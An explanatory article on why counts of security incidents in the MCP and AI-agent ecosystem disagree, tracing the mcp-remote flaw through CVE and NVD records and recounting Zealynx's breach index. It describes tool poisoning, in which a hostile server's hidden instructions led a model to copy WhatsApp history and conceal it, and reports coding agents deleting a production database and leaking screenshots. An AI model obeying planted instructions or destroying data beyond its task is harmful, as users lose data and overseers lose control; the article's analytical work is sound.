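# Measuring security incidents in a young AI ecosystem: breach indices, CVE counts and why they disagree

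## The kinds of record behind an incident count

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and within months developers were using it to give models access to e-mail accounts, code repositories, databases and cloud systems. Several people began counting the security problems that followed. *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) listed nine up to November 2025. Zealynx, a firm that sells MCP security audits, had counted 16 by April 2026. Other totals that spring were more than 40 and about 50.

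The later counts covered more months, which explains some of the spread, but the compilers also counted different things. One entry in a list may be a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to break the software's security, whether or not anyone has. Another may be a proof of concept, in which researchers show, without harming anyone, that an attack works. A third may be a breach, in which someone obtained data without authorization. To interpret a total, readers need to know which records the compiler used and how problems get into those records.

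### MCP and OpenClaw

MCP divides the work between servers and clients. A server is a program that offers an AI model tools, for example to read a code repository or send an e-mail. A client is the part of an AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, that connects to servers and passes the model's requests to them. Developers of either usually start from a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for handling the protocol. Registries help users find servers, and some, such as Smithery, also host them. Flaws turn up in all of these parts. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) accepted 24 MCP vulnerabilities as genuine, of which 11 were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs.

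OpenClaw is a single program, an open-source AI agent that the developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read files, run commands and browse the web. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can share through a public registry.

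This difference affects the counting because many unconnected companies and volunteers write MCP software, and no single organization hears about all of its flaws. Searching by name is also difficult. "MCP" appears in records about chip packaging and Linux drivers too, and He and colleagues discarded most of the 119 records their search returned. OpenClaw's maintainers are responsible for flaws in the project's own code and can publish advisories about them in one place.

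### One flaw, from discovery to the breach lists

In the early months of MCP, servers ran on the same machine as the AI application. Remote servers, which many users share over the internet, came later, and for a while most clients could not connect to them. A free package named mcp-remote, maintained mainly by Glen Maddern, let these clients connect by relaying messages between them and the remote servers.

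The flaw in mcp-remote was in its login step. When a remote server asks the user to log in, it sends mcp-remote the address of a login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a hostile server could send something other than a web address. On Windows, mcp-remote passed the text through PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, which would run commands hidden in it. JFrog's researchers first used this to start the Windows calculator, then found a form of address that let them run any command with full control over its parameters. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had limited control over them. The attack required the user to connect to a malicious server, or to connect over an unencrypted link that someone on the local network could intercept.

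The discovery of the flaw in mcp-remote depended on Or Peles, a researcher at JFrog, which sells software-security products. Researchers choose their own targets, and mcp-remote was an obvious one because Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face all featured it in their guides. A capable researcher might never have examined a little-known package with the same flaw, and then no list would include it.

Maddern fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16, promptly according to JFrog. MCPowered, an unsigned website, dates that release to 17 June 2025. *PT-2025-28894 · Unknown · Mcp-Remote* (2025), an entry for the flaw by the security firm Positive Technologies, gives the same date. If that date is right, users could download the fix about three weeks before the flaw had an official public record. The flaw could have gone without a public record altogether, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing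 it, and a finder who has seen the fix released has no general obligation to write about it.

JFrog did want a record, so it needed a number from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, operates the programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. The programme authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign the numbers. Many CNAs are software vendors that number the flaws in their own products. JFrog is also a CNA, and it reserved CVE-2025-6514 for its finding on 23 June 2025.

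The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) gives the first chance to assign a number to the CNA whose remit best fits the product, which is often the vendor. A CNA "should" assign one if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, expects the flaw to become public and covers the product. "Should" is a recommendation in these rules, and CNAs are expected to use their judgement on hard cases. A finder without JFrog's status would have needed someone else's agreement. Maddern could have asked GitHub, the code-hosting site, which is a CNA for projects that no other CNA covers. If he had been unwilling or impossible to reach, the finder could have gone directly to MITRE, which accepts finders' requests if it judges the claim to be unique and valid. Any of these parties could have concluded that there was no vulnerability.

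A reserved CVE number has no public content. A search of the catalogue would have found nothing under this one until JFrog filled it in on 9 July 2025, at 12:41 UTC. In the CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), JFrog supplied a one-sentence description, the affected versions, three links and a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, which it had calculated itself. If neither JFrog nor anyone else had disclosed the flaw, the rules would have required JFrog to reject the number.

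CISA added a note to the record 24 minutes after publication with the entry "Exploitation: none", where exploitation means use against a real target. The note therefore reflects only what CISA knew at that time. A copy of the record from November 2026 still has the same note with the same timestamp.

At 13:15 the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST maintains. The NVD takes in every published CVE record without anyone having to approve it. NIST's analysts decide whether to enrich an entry by adding details such as their own severity score and a list of affected products. They had not enriched this one by November 2025, when OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a mirror of the public data, still listed its NVD status as "Awaiting Analysis". By the following spring the status was "Deferred".

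The reason was the volume of submissions, which NIST (2026) announced on 15 April had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen behind. From then on they would enrich only priority records, and they set aside the backlog from before March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, priority goes to flaws attackers are known to have used, software the US federal government uses, and software defined as critical by a 2021 executive order. In November 2026 the only severity score in the mcp-remote entry was still JFrog's, according to the copy at GCVE (2025), another mirror of the public data. NIST has never added its own assessment of this flaw, although an NVD listing can look like a second opinion.

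The flaw appeared in other catalogues the same day. GitHub's advisory, copied in GCVE's *GHSA-6XPM-GGF7-WC3P* (2025), came out at 15:30. It repeats JFrog's description word for word, which suggests that GitHub took the text from the CVE record. JFrog's own advisory has a separate number, as do the entries in the European Union's vulnerability database and at Positive Technologies. This one flaw therefore has five identifiers, and someone who added up the databases without matching the entries would count it five times.

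A breach index is a hand-compiled list of security events in one ecosystem, and each compiler then decided whether to include the flaw. Maheshwar, who writes for the access-control company AuthZed, included it in November 2025 and gave the package's downloads as more than 437,000. Zealynx also included it, citing AuthZed rather than JFrog or the CVE record.

Later accounts made stronger claims than JFrog's report. JFrog reported a demonstration and named no victims, although it called the result the first full remote code execution "in a real-world scenario". The Positive Technologies entry called it the first documented real-world case. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* covered it in a series about problems that Docker said had been "successfully exploited against actual organizations and developers". JFrog's article does not support that much larger claim.

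### What one entry means

A person who sets out to count security problems can draw on five kinds of source.

| Source | Who writes an entry | What one entry means |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record and its NVD copy | A CNA | The CNA judged that a product has a flaw that someone could exploit |
| GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) | A project's maintainers, or GitHub | A package or project has a flaw that its users should know about |
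| Vendor disclosure | The company behind the product | The company acknowledges a flaw or an intrusion, in its own words |
| Known exploited vulnerability (KEV) list | CISA; the firm VulnCheck keeps a separate list | Attackers have used a flaw, or have tried to |
| Breach index or press report | A compiler or journalist | The writer came across an account of a problem and thought it belonged |

CVE records are the most uniform of these, but CNAs differ in how readily they assign numbers. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built on the catalogue, gives the example of Linux. The Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of bug fixes, which raised the worldwide totals for 2024 and 2025 although Linux had not suddenly become less secure. For AI tools, it also matters that the catalogue covers only flaws in products and that its rules forbid CNAs to treat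 general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. In September 2025, researchers found a package that posed as the MCP server of the e-mail service Postmark and secretly copied every message to an attacker. Users of the package lost data, but Zealynx's table lists no CVE number for it.

Maintainers publish GHSAs themselves. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that they can draft an advisory in private, work on the fix with the person who reported the flaw, and then release the text to their users. Asking GitHub for a CVE number is optional, so a project that publishes many advisories but requests few CVE numbers will look much worse in a GHSA count than in a CVE count. Some flaws also appear in both counts, as with mcp-remote, so adding the counts makes the total too high.

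Vendor disclosures follow no common format. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, discovered a bug in its MCP feature that could have let one customer see another customer's projects and tasks. Both Maheshwar and Zealynx list this incident, again without a CVE number. A notice that customers could have seen each other's data does not establish that they did, and usually only the company has the logs needed to check.

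KEV lists come closest to a record of attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for its list: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines does not count, and neither does a proof of concept. The mcp-remote flaw was not on CISA's list in May 2026. The fake Postmark server could not be listed without a CVE number, regardless of how many people had installed it.

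Breach indices have the loosest criteria for inclusion. Maheshwar's nine entries include the security firm Invariant Labs' demonstration of how to steal a user's WhatsApp history, the Asana bug, the mcp-remote flaw and the fake Postmark server. Of these four, only the fake Postmark server involved a known attacker. Press reports also tend to share a source, so ten articles can amount to one piece of evidence. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* covered the flaw on the day it was announced and attributed its account of the danger to JFrog.

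### Four biases

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) set out the general problem more than a decade before anyone was counting MCP flaws. Steve Christey edited the CVE list at MITRE, and Brian Martin helped run another catalogue, the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database. They wrote the paper for a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and were plainly exasperated that people kept using figures from their databases to compare the security of rival products without asking how the databases worked. The paper follows a flaw through seven steps, from a researcher's choice of software to a database editor's decision to list it, and names four biases that can enter the count. Its evidence is a few cases from their own work, and it does not estimate the size of any bias, so readers can use it to learn what to look for in a total but not how far to correct it.

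Selection bias comes from what people choose to examine and which sources a database's editors have time to monitor. Christey and Martin recalled that in August 2008 a single researcher with a simple method for finding one type of flaw caused a spike that stood out in ten years of data. The first two entries in Maheshwar's MCP timeline, the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks, come from Invariant Labs.

Publication bias arises when researchers make only some of their findings public. One prominent researcher of flaws in industrial control systems had stopped releasing details by 2013, because withholding them gave his new business an advantage over its competitors. In the MCP ecosystem, Zealynx reports the flaws it finds in paid audits to its clients and leaves them out of its index.

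Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in how many identifiers a set of flaws receives. The same ten vulnerabilities may get one number in one database and ten in another, which they regarded as the most common source of trouble in vulnerability statistics. Zealynx's table puts three flaws in mcp-server-git, an MCP server from Anthropic, in one row, while He and colleagues count them as three. The mcp-remote case involved a similar but less visible choice. The malicious address passed through code from the official MCP SDK, then mcp-remote itself, and then a general-purpose package for opening links, but JFrog wrote only one record, against mcp-remote.

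Measurement bias covers mistakes in how someone verifies, scores or describes a flaw. For instance, vague reports often receive the highest severity score because the analyst lacks details and assumes the worst. An example from MCP is the mcp-remote flaw, which OpenCVE still listed as having no vendor fix in May 2026, ten months after JFrog announced that version 0.1.16 fixed it.

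## What counts as an incident

Some lists of breaches include the mcp-remote flaw, although JFrog's report named no victim. Whether it belongs there depends on what "breach" and "incident" mean. Lists of AI security problems use these words for four situations: a program contains a flaw; researchers have demonstrated, on their own machines and accounts, an attack that uses the flaw; someone has attacked a real target; or someone has suffered harm, such as stolen data, lost money or an outage.

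Each situation needs different evidence. A programmer can check a flaw by reading the code, and other researchers can repeat a demonstration if its authors publish the steps. An investigator needs logs, captured malware or an account from the target to show that an attack took place. Harm is the hardest to establish from outside, because victims often do not know what an intruder took and may have reasons to keep quiet if they do.

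Harm can also come without an attack. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI problems, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, was down for 30 hours, and its customers lost reservations and records. Conversely, many attacks fail and harm nobody. To describe both kinds of event correctly, anyone compiling incidents has to record the attack and the harm separately.

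### The OECD's definitions and the security definition

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has defined terms for governments that want to compare AI problems. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

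Security teams use "incident" differently. *Introduction to Incidents*, a set of study notes, quotes a widely taught NIST definition that covers any violation, or immediate threat of violation, of an organisation's security rules, acceptable-use rules or normal security practice. By this definition, an intruder who enters a network and leaves without taking anything has caused an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, the same intrusion would probably be a hazard, and only if an AI system played a part in it. The PocketOS deletion meets the OECD's test for an incident because customers lost data. Whether it was also a security incident depends on whether anyone had forbidden the agent to delete the database.

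*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also defines an incident as an event that causes harm, directly or indirectly, and that involves the use of an AI agent. In one example, an agent sends out private information after a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as instructions.

In August 2026, an industry alliance proposed a confidential channel where organisations could report near misses and misbehaviour by agents as well as security incidents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Companies might report things there that they would never publish, but outsiders could count these reports only if the alliance released them.

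The OECD's definitions are clearer than the labels in its monitor. The OECD offers the monitor to policymakers as an evidence base, but an AI system writes the summaries and the reasons for each label. A notice warns readers not to take the entries as official OECD views. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a security vendor's warning that companies are adopting AI agents faster than they can govern them. The monitor labelled it a hazard because the article predicted harm but reported none. Hazard counts therefore include some vend'ors' publications.

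Surveys cause a further problem, because one entry can stand for any number of events. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) is an entry about a survey by the security firm Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents said they had experienced AI-driven social engineering, or deception of staff, in the past 12 months. The survey may reflect hundreds of attacks, but another compiler could not look up any of them from this figure.

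A flaw is hardest to distinguish from harm when a server is exposed. In 2024 the firm Legit Security found hundreds of AI servers and databases containing e-mails, financial records and access keys that anyone on the internet could read. The OECD monitor's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) treats this as a breach of confidentiality. Its *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) takes the same approach, attributing "actual harms" to more than 1,800 exposed OpenClaw installations. Neither entry's summary identifies anyone who took the data. If a researcher can read a server, a criminal could have read it too, and the owner may be able to tell from the logs, if there are any, whether one did.

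### Three MCP cases

The WhatsApp case of April 2025 depended on how MCP presents tools to a model. When an AI application connects to a server, the server sends a description of each of its tools. The application puts the descriptions from all connected servers into the text the model reads, so one server's description can affect how the model uses another server's tools. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a description, a technique known as tool poisoning.

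Invariant Labs built a malicious server that offered a "random fact of the day" and connected it to an agent that already used whatsapp-mcp, a legitimate server for reading and sending messages. According to a catalogue of MCP attacks in *mcp-security-workshop* (sammorrowdrums, 2026), hidden instructions told the model to fetch the user's earlier messages before sending any WhatsApp message, put them all into the new one, and never mention it. Maheshwar adds that the messages went to a phone number the attacker controlled. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the legitimate server could already read the user's chats.

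Invariant Labs showed that the attack worked. Neither write-up names a victim or gives a CVE number. The number may be missing because no single product was clearly at fault. The WhatsApp server sent messages as its developers intended, and the weakness was in how applications combine servers that have no reason to trust each other. The demonstration would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. It would not be a security incident if the researchers used only their own accounts.

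Asana's case, in June 2025, involved a live service with real customers. A company that keeps many customers' data in one system has to check that each user belongs to the organisation whose data they request. Asana's MCP feature had a logic error in this check, so even an ordinary request, with no attacker involved, might have returned the wrong customer's data. Maheshwar, citing the security firm UpGuard, writes that the data was "potentially accessible" and does not report that any customer saw it. This establishes a flaw and an exposure, but it is uncertain whether any harm resulted. Maheshwar gives no CVE number for this case either.

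The malicious Postmark package of September 2025 is the only one of the three cases with an attacker. The server, postmark-mcp, added the attacker as a hidden recipient of every e-mail it sent, exposing users' memos, invoices and other mail. Sammorrowdrums calls this a real-world "rug pull", in which a tool behaves properly until users have approved it and then changes. Maheshwar does not say how many victims there were or what the attacker did with the messages. The method was much simpler than the WhatsApp attack, because the server could copy the mail itself without deceiving the model. Maheshwar lists no CVE number for this case or the other two. For the Postmark package, the catalogue's rule against numbering malicious code would explain why.

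All three cases appear in Maheshwar's list under the title "breaches". Maheshwar labels entries as either "data at risk" or "data breached", but the labels do not match the evidence. Six of the nine entries are labelled "data breached". One of these is another demonstration by Invariant Labs, against GitHub's MCP server, and another concerns flaws in Anthropic's file server through which data "could be impacted". Going by Maheshwar's own descriptions, only one of the nine entries, Postmark, involves a malicious attacker.

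Other lists have the same problem with titles. Oso, a company that sells access controls, publishes a list called *AI Agents Gone Rogue*. Its entry on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is headed "Moltbook Database Breach", but it describes the impact as a greater risk of leaks and the outcome as mainly warnings from researchers.

Research on live systems is difficult to classify for anyone compiling a list of incidents. Maheshwar's list includes the registry Smithery because the security firm GitGuardian found a flaw in how Smithery built the MCP servers it hosts. By changing one setting, a user could make Smithery's system package files from its own home directory. Those files included a credential that gave control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them MCP servers. The credential and the customers behind it were real, but the people who obtained it were researchers.

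Under the rules of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, "a proof of concept against a live system is still a demonstration." Enkrypt AI, which tests AI systems for security flaws, puts each event in one of four classes: an attack or misuse in the wild, a safety failure with no adversary, a disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration. Its curators separately record whether a real party suffered consequences. The PocketOS deletion would be a safety failure with harm, and a failed attack would be an attack in the wild without harm. Research that accidentally damaged a live system could also count as harmful.

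Enkrypt AI writes that when lists mix harm with demonstrations, "once mixed the counts mean nothing". This is a fair warning about a list that gives only a total, but it is too strong if the compiler has labelled each entry as harm or demonstration, because readers can then count the two separately.

### AI as the target and AI as the tool

The three MCP cases concern weaknesses in AI software, but other compilers count attacks in which criminals used AI against ordinary targets. *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), a bulletin from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), separates the two by sorting news into the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, attacks that misuse AI, and AI safety.

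The website *AI Hacking Incidents* collects published reports of cyberattacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of having done so. Many of its early entries are frauds with cloned voices or faces, such as the deepfake video call that deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. None of the three MCP cases meets this criterion. Invariant Labs was demonstrating an attack, Asana had a bug, and neither Maheshwar nor sammorrowdrums suggests that the Postmark attacker used AI. The Arup fraud, in turn, does not belong in a list of MCP breaches, because it involved no MCP software. Two careful compilers could therefore publish totals for "AI security incidents" that share no entries.

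Even this site has a few entries where AI was the target, including one about fraudulent prompts to an AI agent called AIXBT. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, deliberately included both attacks on AI and attacks that used AI in its round-up for the second quarter of 2025. One entry is about hidden prompts in the descriptions of AI tools. Another is about a fraud in Hong Kong, where scammers used cloned voices to pass banks' voice checks and steal money.

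The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, covers a still wider range. Incident 1263 is an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's coding agent. Incident 1789 is an invited security test in which the firm Cathedral reportedly used AI agents to reach Anthropic's internal business systems in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed limited access to contact details and basic account records, and said Cathedral had not fully followed the testing rules. The database counts each as one incident. Sorting entries by victim would also be misleading in the Cathedral case. Anthropic is an AI company, but the agents got into ordinary business systems through third-party software, so AI was the tool rather than the target.

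Lists of attacks leave out damage that AI agents cause without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, counts 188 such cases. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* puts them in the same table as software flaws. On 30 September 2026 it listed coding agents that had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations. The entry for the day before was a flaw in the official MCP kit for Python that could let malicious servers steal login credentials. The screenshots had become public, while the summary of the Python flaw described what attackers could do. PointGuard's stated rule allows both. CIO Influence reported that the tracker covers "documented incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities" and had nearly 80 entries at the time.

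### How much a total shrinks

Three databases from 2026 show how much these choices matter. The Orca AI Incident Archive collects security events involving AI agents and belongs to OrcaRouter, a service developers use to access AI models. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reported that the archive held 354 records from December 2024 to 22 September 2026. Only 138 of these were categorized as incidents. Of the rest, 85 were research, 70 policy, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. Orca classed 127 of the 354 records as having confirmed harm and 45 as critical severity.

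The total of 354 therefore includes much more than attacks on AI agents. Seventy of the records concern policy rather than security events, and the 127 harmful cases may not all be attacks, since an agent can do damage through its own mistake.

*AI Hacking Incidents* starts from a narrower rule, as every entry is supposed to be one attack operation. It had 289 on 17 November 2026. The site grades each by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved:

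- "Confirmed" means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or the provider's records.
- "Strong" means that a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as comments in the code that look like a language model's work.
- "Suspected" means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

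The site grades 146 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. These grades concern the use of AI, not harm. For example, the site grades an attempt to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password-manager company, with a cloned voice as "confirmed", although the entry's title calls it an attempt. Under the site's definitions, "146 confirmed" therefore does not mean 146 successful attacks.

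Attacks can also be filtered by how many independent publishers reported them. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more publishers, while 201 have one, and the site's only source for the other 31 is an incident database. Requiring at least two publishers guards against a single mistaken report, but it also removes some good evidence. When an AI company finds hackers in its own usage records, it may be the only organisation able to see what they did. Its report alone can be more reliable than two reports from firms that inferred the use of AI from a piece of code.

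The publishers also have to be independent of each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and score the severity of harm in ten categories. PointGuard AI lists both the initiative and the database as sources for its tracker. If these two sources agree about an event, their agreement may be one report counted twice, because the model's scores add no evidence beyond what the report contains.

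*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), by the security writer behind *AI Hacking Incidents*, describes an index of free attack tools built around AI agents. The index applies almost the same steps to each tool: whether it exists, whether attackers have used it, and whether it is tied to a breach.

| Collection | What the number covers | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
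| Orca archive | All records | 354 | 100% |
| | Records in the category of incidents | 138 | 39% |
| | Records with confirmed harm | 127 | 36% |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | All reported attacks | 289 | 100% |
| | Confirmed use of AI | 146 | 51% |
| | Two or more independent publishers | 57 | 20% |
| | AI ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| Miessler's tool index | All attack tools | 154 | 100% |
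| | Tools seen in real attacks | 14 | 9% |
| | Tools tied to confirmed breaches | 7 | 5% |

The rows for a collection are not always subsets of one another. Some of the 57 attacks with several publishers may have a weaker grade than "confirmed", so at most 57 pass both tests. The live totals also change. Miessler's newsletter of 18 November gave 286 attacks, three fewer than the site's page with data to 17 November, so a figure from either needs a date and a source.

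Totals from different databases are not comparable even when they cover the same period. RuntimeAI, which keeps another database, counted 126 incidents for September 2026. Orca had counted 51 by the 22nd of that month, a rate that would give about 70 for the full month. OWASP was far more selective earlier in the year. Claw Times reported that OWASP's round-up for 1 January to 11 April contained eight incidents. Someone would have to match Orca's and RuntimeAI's lists entry by entry to find out how much of the gap between them comes from definitions and how much from more searching.

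## How a breach index is compiled, and one index recounted

Matching Orca's records with RuntimeAI's would be slow, but the lists of MCP breaches are short enough to check by hand. Zealynx presents its MCP Breach Index as the canonical record of such breaches because, it says, nobody else keeps one. The index had 16 rows in June 2026. Some of the figures in the summary above the table and the commentary below it do not match those rows.

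### How compilers build a list

Compilers find entries by reading security news and CVE records, and some also take submissions from the public. Zealynx gives an e-mail address for disclosures it has missed. MCP Manager's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities*, from a company that sells a gateway for controlling MCP traffic, accepts contributions through GitHub. Contributors supply a name, the date reported, the affected servers, a category, a description and mitigations, and the company offers to fill in whatever they leave blank. The six fields don't include a source or whether anyone attacked a real target.

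The compiler also needs a rule for what to include. Zealynx requires a public disclosure, a direct connection to MCP, and a primary source that readers can check the entry against. It excludes AI application flaws that are not specific to MCP, and proofs of concept "without production impact". The catalogue in *mcp-security-workshop*, by contrast, leaves out theoretical risks but accepts any attack that someone has shown to work. The WhatsApp demonstration qualifies under that rule, but whether it belongs in Zealynx's index depends on what "production impact" means.

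Academic compilers usually document their search as well as their inclusion rule. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 records. Two of its researchers judged that 35 of these concerned open-source MCP servers. The team then searched the advisories and issues of 100 GitHub projects for words such as "security", and ended with 53 flaws in 45 servers. Readers can repeat the search and dispute individual decisions. Zealynx explains what qualifies for its index but not where it looked, so readers cannot tell whether it rejected a missing flaw or never found it.

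Compilers then decide how much to put in one row. Anthropic's Filesystem server, which lets a model read and write files inside a folder the user chooses, had two flaws. It followed symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) even when they led outside the folder. It also checked only whether a requested path began with the folder's name, so permission for a folder called "project" would also have opened one called "project-private". Beber reported both flaws for the security firm Cymulate in *EscapeRoute*. MCP Manager gives each flaw its own entry, while Zealynx and Maheshwar combine them. Separate entries make sense if the index counts flaws, and a combined entry makes sense if it counts disclosures, but a reader comparing totals needs to know which the compiler chose.

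Compilers also have to choose which date to give an incident. Zealynx and Maheshwar both put the Smithery flaw in October 2025, when GitGuardian's research came out. According to MCP Manager, Smithery had fixed it by 15 June. A monthly chart of either list would therefore show the flaw four months after it was fixed.

### The recount

The table below condenses Zealynx's 16 rows. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 and treats 9.0 or more as critical. "Finder" means Zealynx cites the company that discovered the problem.

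| Row | Date | Software | CVE numbers | Score | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 2025 | WhatsApp server | 0 | none | Finder |
| 2 | May 2025 | GitHub server | 0 | none | AuthZed |
| 3 | Jun 2025 | Asana server | 0 | none | AuthZed |
| 4 | Jun 2025 | MCP Inspector | 1 | 9.4 | Finder |
| 5 | Jul 2025 | mcp-remote | 1 | 9.6 | AuthZed |
| 6 | Jul 2025 | Cursor ("MCPoison") | 1 | 8.8 | Another firm |
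| 7 | Aug 2025 | Cursor ("CurXecute") | 1 | 9.8 | NVD |
| 8 | Aug 2025 | Filesystem server | 2 | 7.3 | Finder |
| 9 | Sep 2025 | Fake Postmark server | 0 | none | AuthZed |
| 10 | Sep 2025 | Flowise | 1 | 10.0 | NVD |
| 11 | Oct 2025 | Smithery | 0 | none | AuthZed |
| 12 | Oct 2025 | Framelink Figma server | 1 | 8.0 | NVD |
| 13 | Jan 2026 | mcp-server-git | 3 | 9.1 | News report |
| 14 | Jan 2026 | gemini-mcp-tool | 1 | 9.8 | NVD |
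| 15 | Mar 2026 | nginx-ui | 1 | 9.8 | NVD |
| 16 | Apr 2026 | Official MCP SDKs | 9 | "Critical" | Finder |

The total of 16 is correct, and five rows have no CVE number. Zealynx's summary gives "at least 14 CVEs", but the table lists 22: 13 in rows 4 to 15 and nine in row 16, where "incl." suggests there are more. "At least 14" is true but an odd way to describe 22. Zealynx may have counted row 16 as a single CVE, which gives 14, or counted only the CVEs in the four rows from 2026, which also total 14. Without a note on how the firm counted, readers can't tell whether either explanation is right.

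The summary also counts five CVEs with scores of 9.0 or more, but seven rows have such a score, and Zealynx labels row 16 critical without giving a number. The summary may predate the scores now in the table. For row 7, Zealynx gives 9.8, but SecurityWeek reported 8.6. For row 13, Zealynx gives 9.1 and cites the news site The Hacker News (2026), whose highest score for the row's three flaws is 8.8, though Intruder's *CVE-2025-68145* does list 9.1 for one of them. With the two lower scores, exactly five rows reach 9.0.

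Zealynx writes that five of the "7 incidents disclosed since November 2025" involved a compromise of the supply chain, meaning the packages and services that developers build on. The table has only four rows from that period, and Zealynx's examples include the Postmark package and Smithery, which the table dates to September and October. Seven is the number of rows that do not appear in Maheshwar's AuthZed timeline, published on 25 November 2025. Zealynx may have counted every incident missing from that timeline as more recent than it, although three of the seven are from the summer and early autumn of 2025.

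The chronology also contains an error. Zealynx says OWASP recognised tool poisoning "twenty months" after Invariant Labs described it in April 2025, but it dates the OWASP document to 9 December 2025, which is eight months later. The evidence does support Zealynx's statement that at least nine of the 16 incidents lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. The descriptions in eight rows amount to this, and The Hacker News reports the same outcome for the mcp-server-git flaws.

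The summary gives too few CVEs (the table has 22) and too few critical rows (the table has seven or eight). Only its figure of seven recent incidents is too high. A firm trying to alarm its readers would have used the higher counts, so the more likely cause is that someone updated the table without revising the text, which is common on pages that grow by additions. Readers who quote the summary still pass on the wrong numbers.

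The rule against demonstrations is harder to reconcile with the table. Rows 1 and 2 are Invariant Labs' demonstrations, and JFrog named no victim of the mcp-remote flaw in row 5. The Hacker News describes row 13 as a disclosure by researchers, who worked out an attack scenario. CISA's notes on both Cursor flaws, in GCVE's copies of the records, read "Exploitation: none". So does the note on one of the Filesystem flaws in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53109*. The Cursor notes date from early August 2025, so they cannot rule out later attacks, but they don't support including those rows as attacks.

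Zealynx may use "production impact" to mean that the flawed software was in real use. That would explain why these rows are in the index, but the exclusion would then rule out almost no flaws in released products. If the phrase means that something happened to a real user or service, the clearest cases are the Postmark package and the Asana bug. Smithery is arguable, since the people known to have gained access were researchers.

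Zealynx itself switches between the two meanings. It answers yes to the question of whether anyone has exploited MCP vulnerabilities in production, and cites the flaws in MCP Inspector, mcp-remote and Flowise, then the Postmark case. It gives CVE numbers and severity scores for the first three, but describes what an attacker did only for Postmark.

### Where the entries came from

Zealynx says every entry is based on an official advisory, a CVE in the NVD or a disclosure from a reputable security firm. Nine of the 16 rows cite the NVD or whoever found the problem. Five cite AuthZed, which publishes Maheshwar's timeline but did not discover any of the problems itself. Row 13 cites a news report. Row 6 cites the company TrueFoundry, although Zealynx elsewhere credits Check Point Research with naming the flaw.

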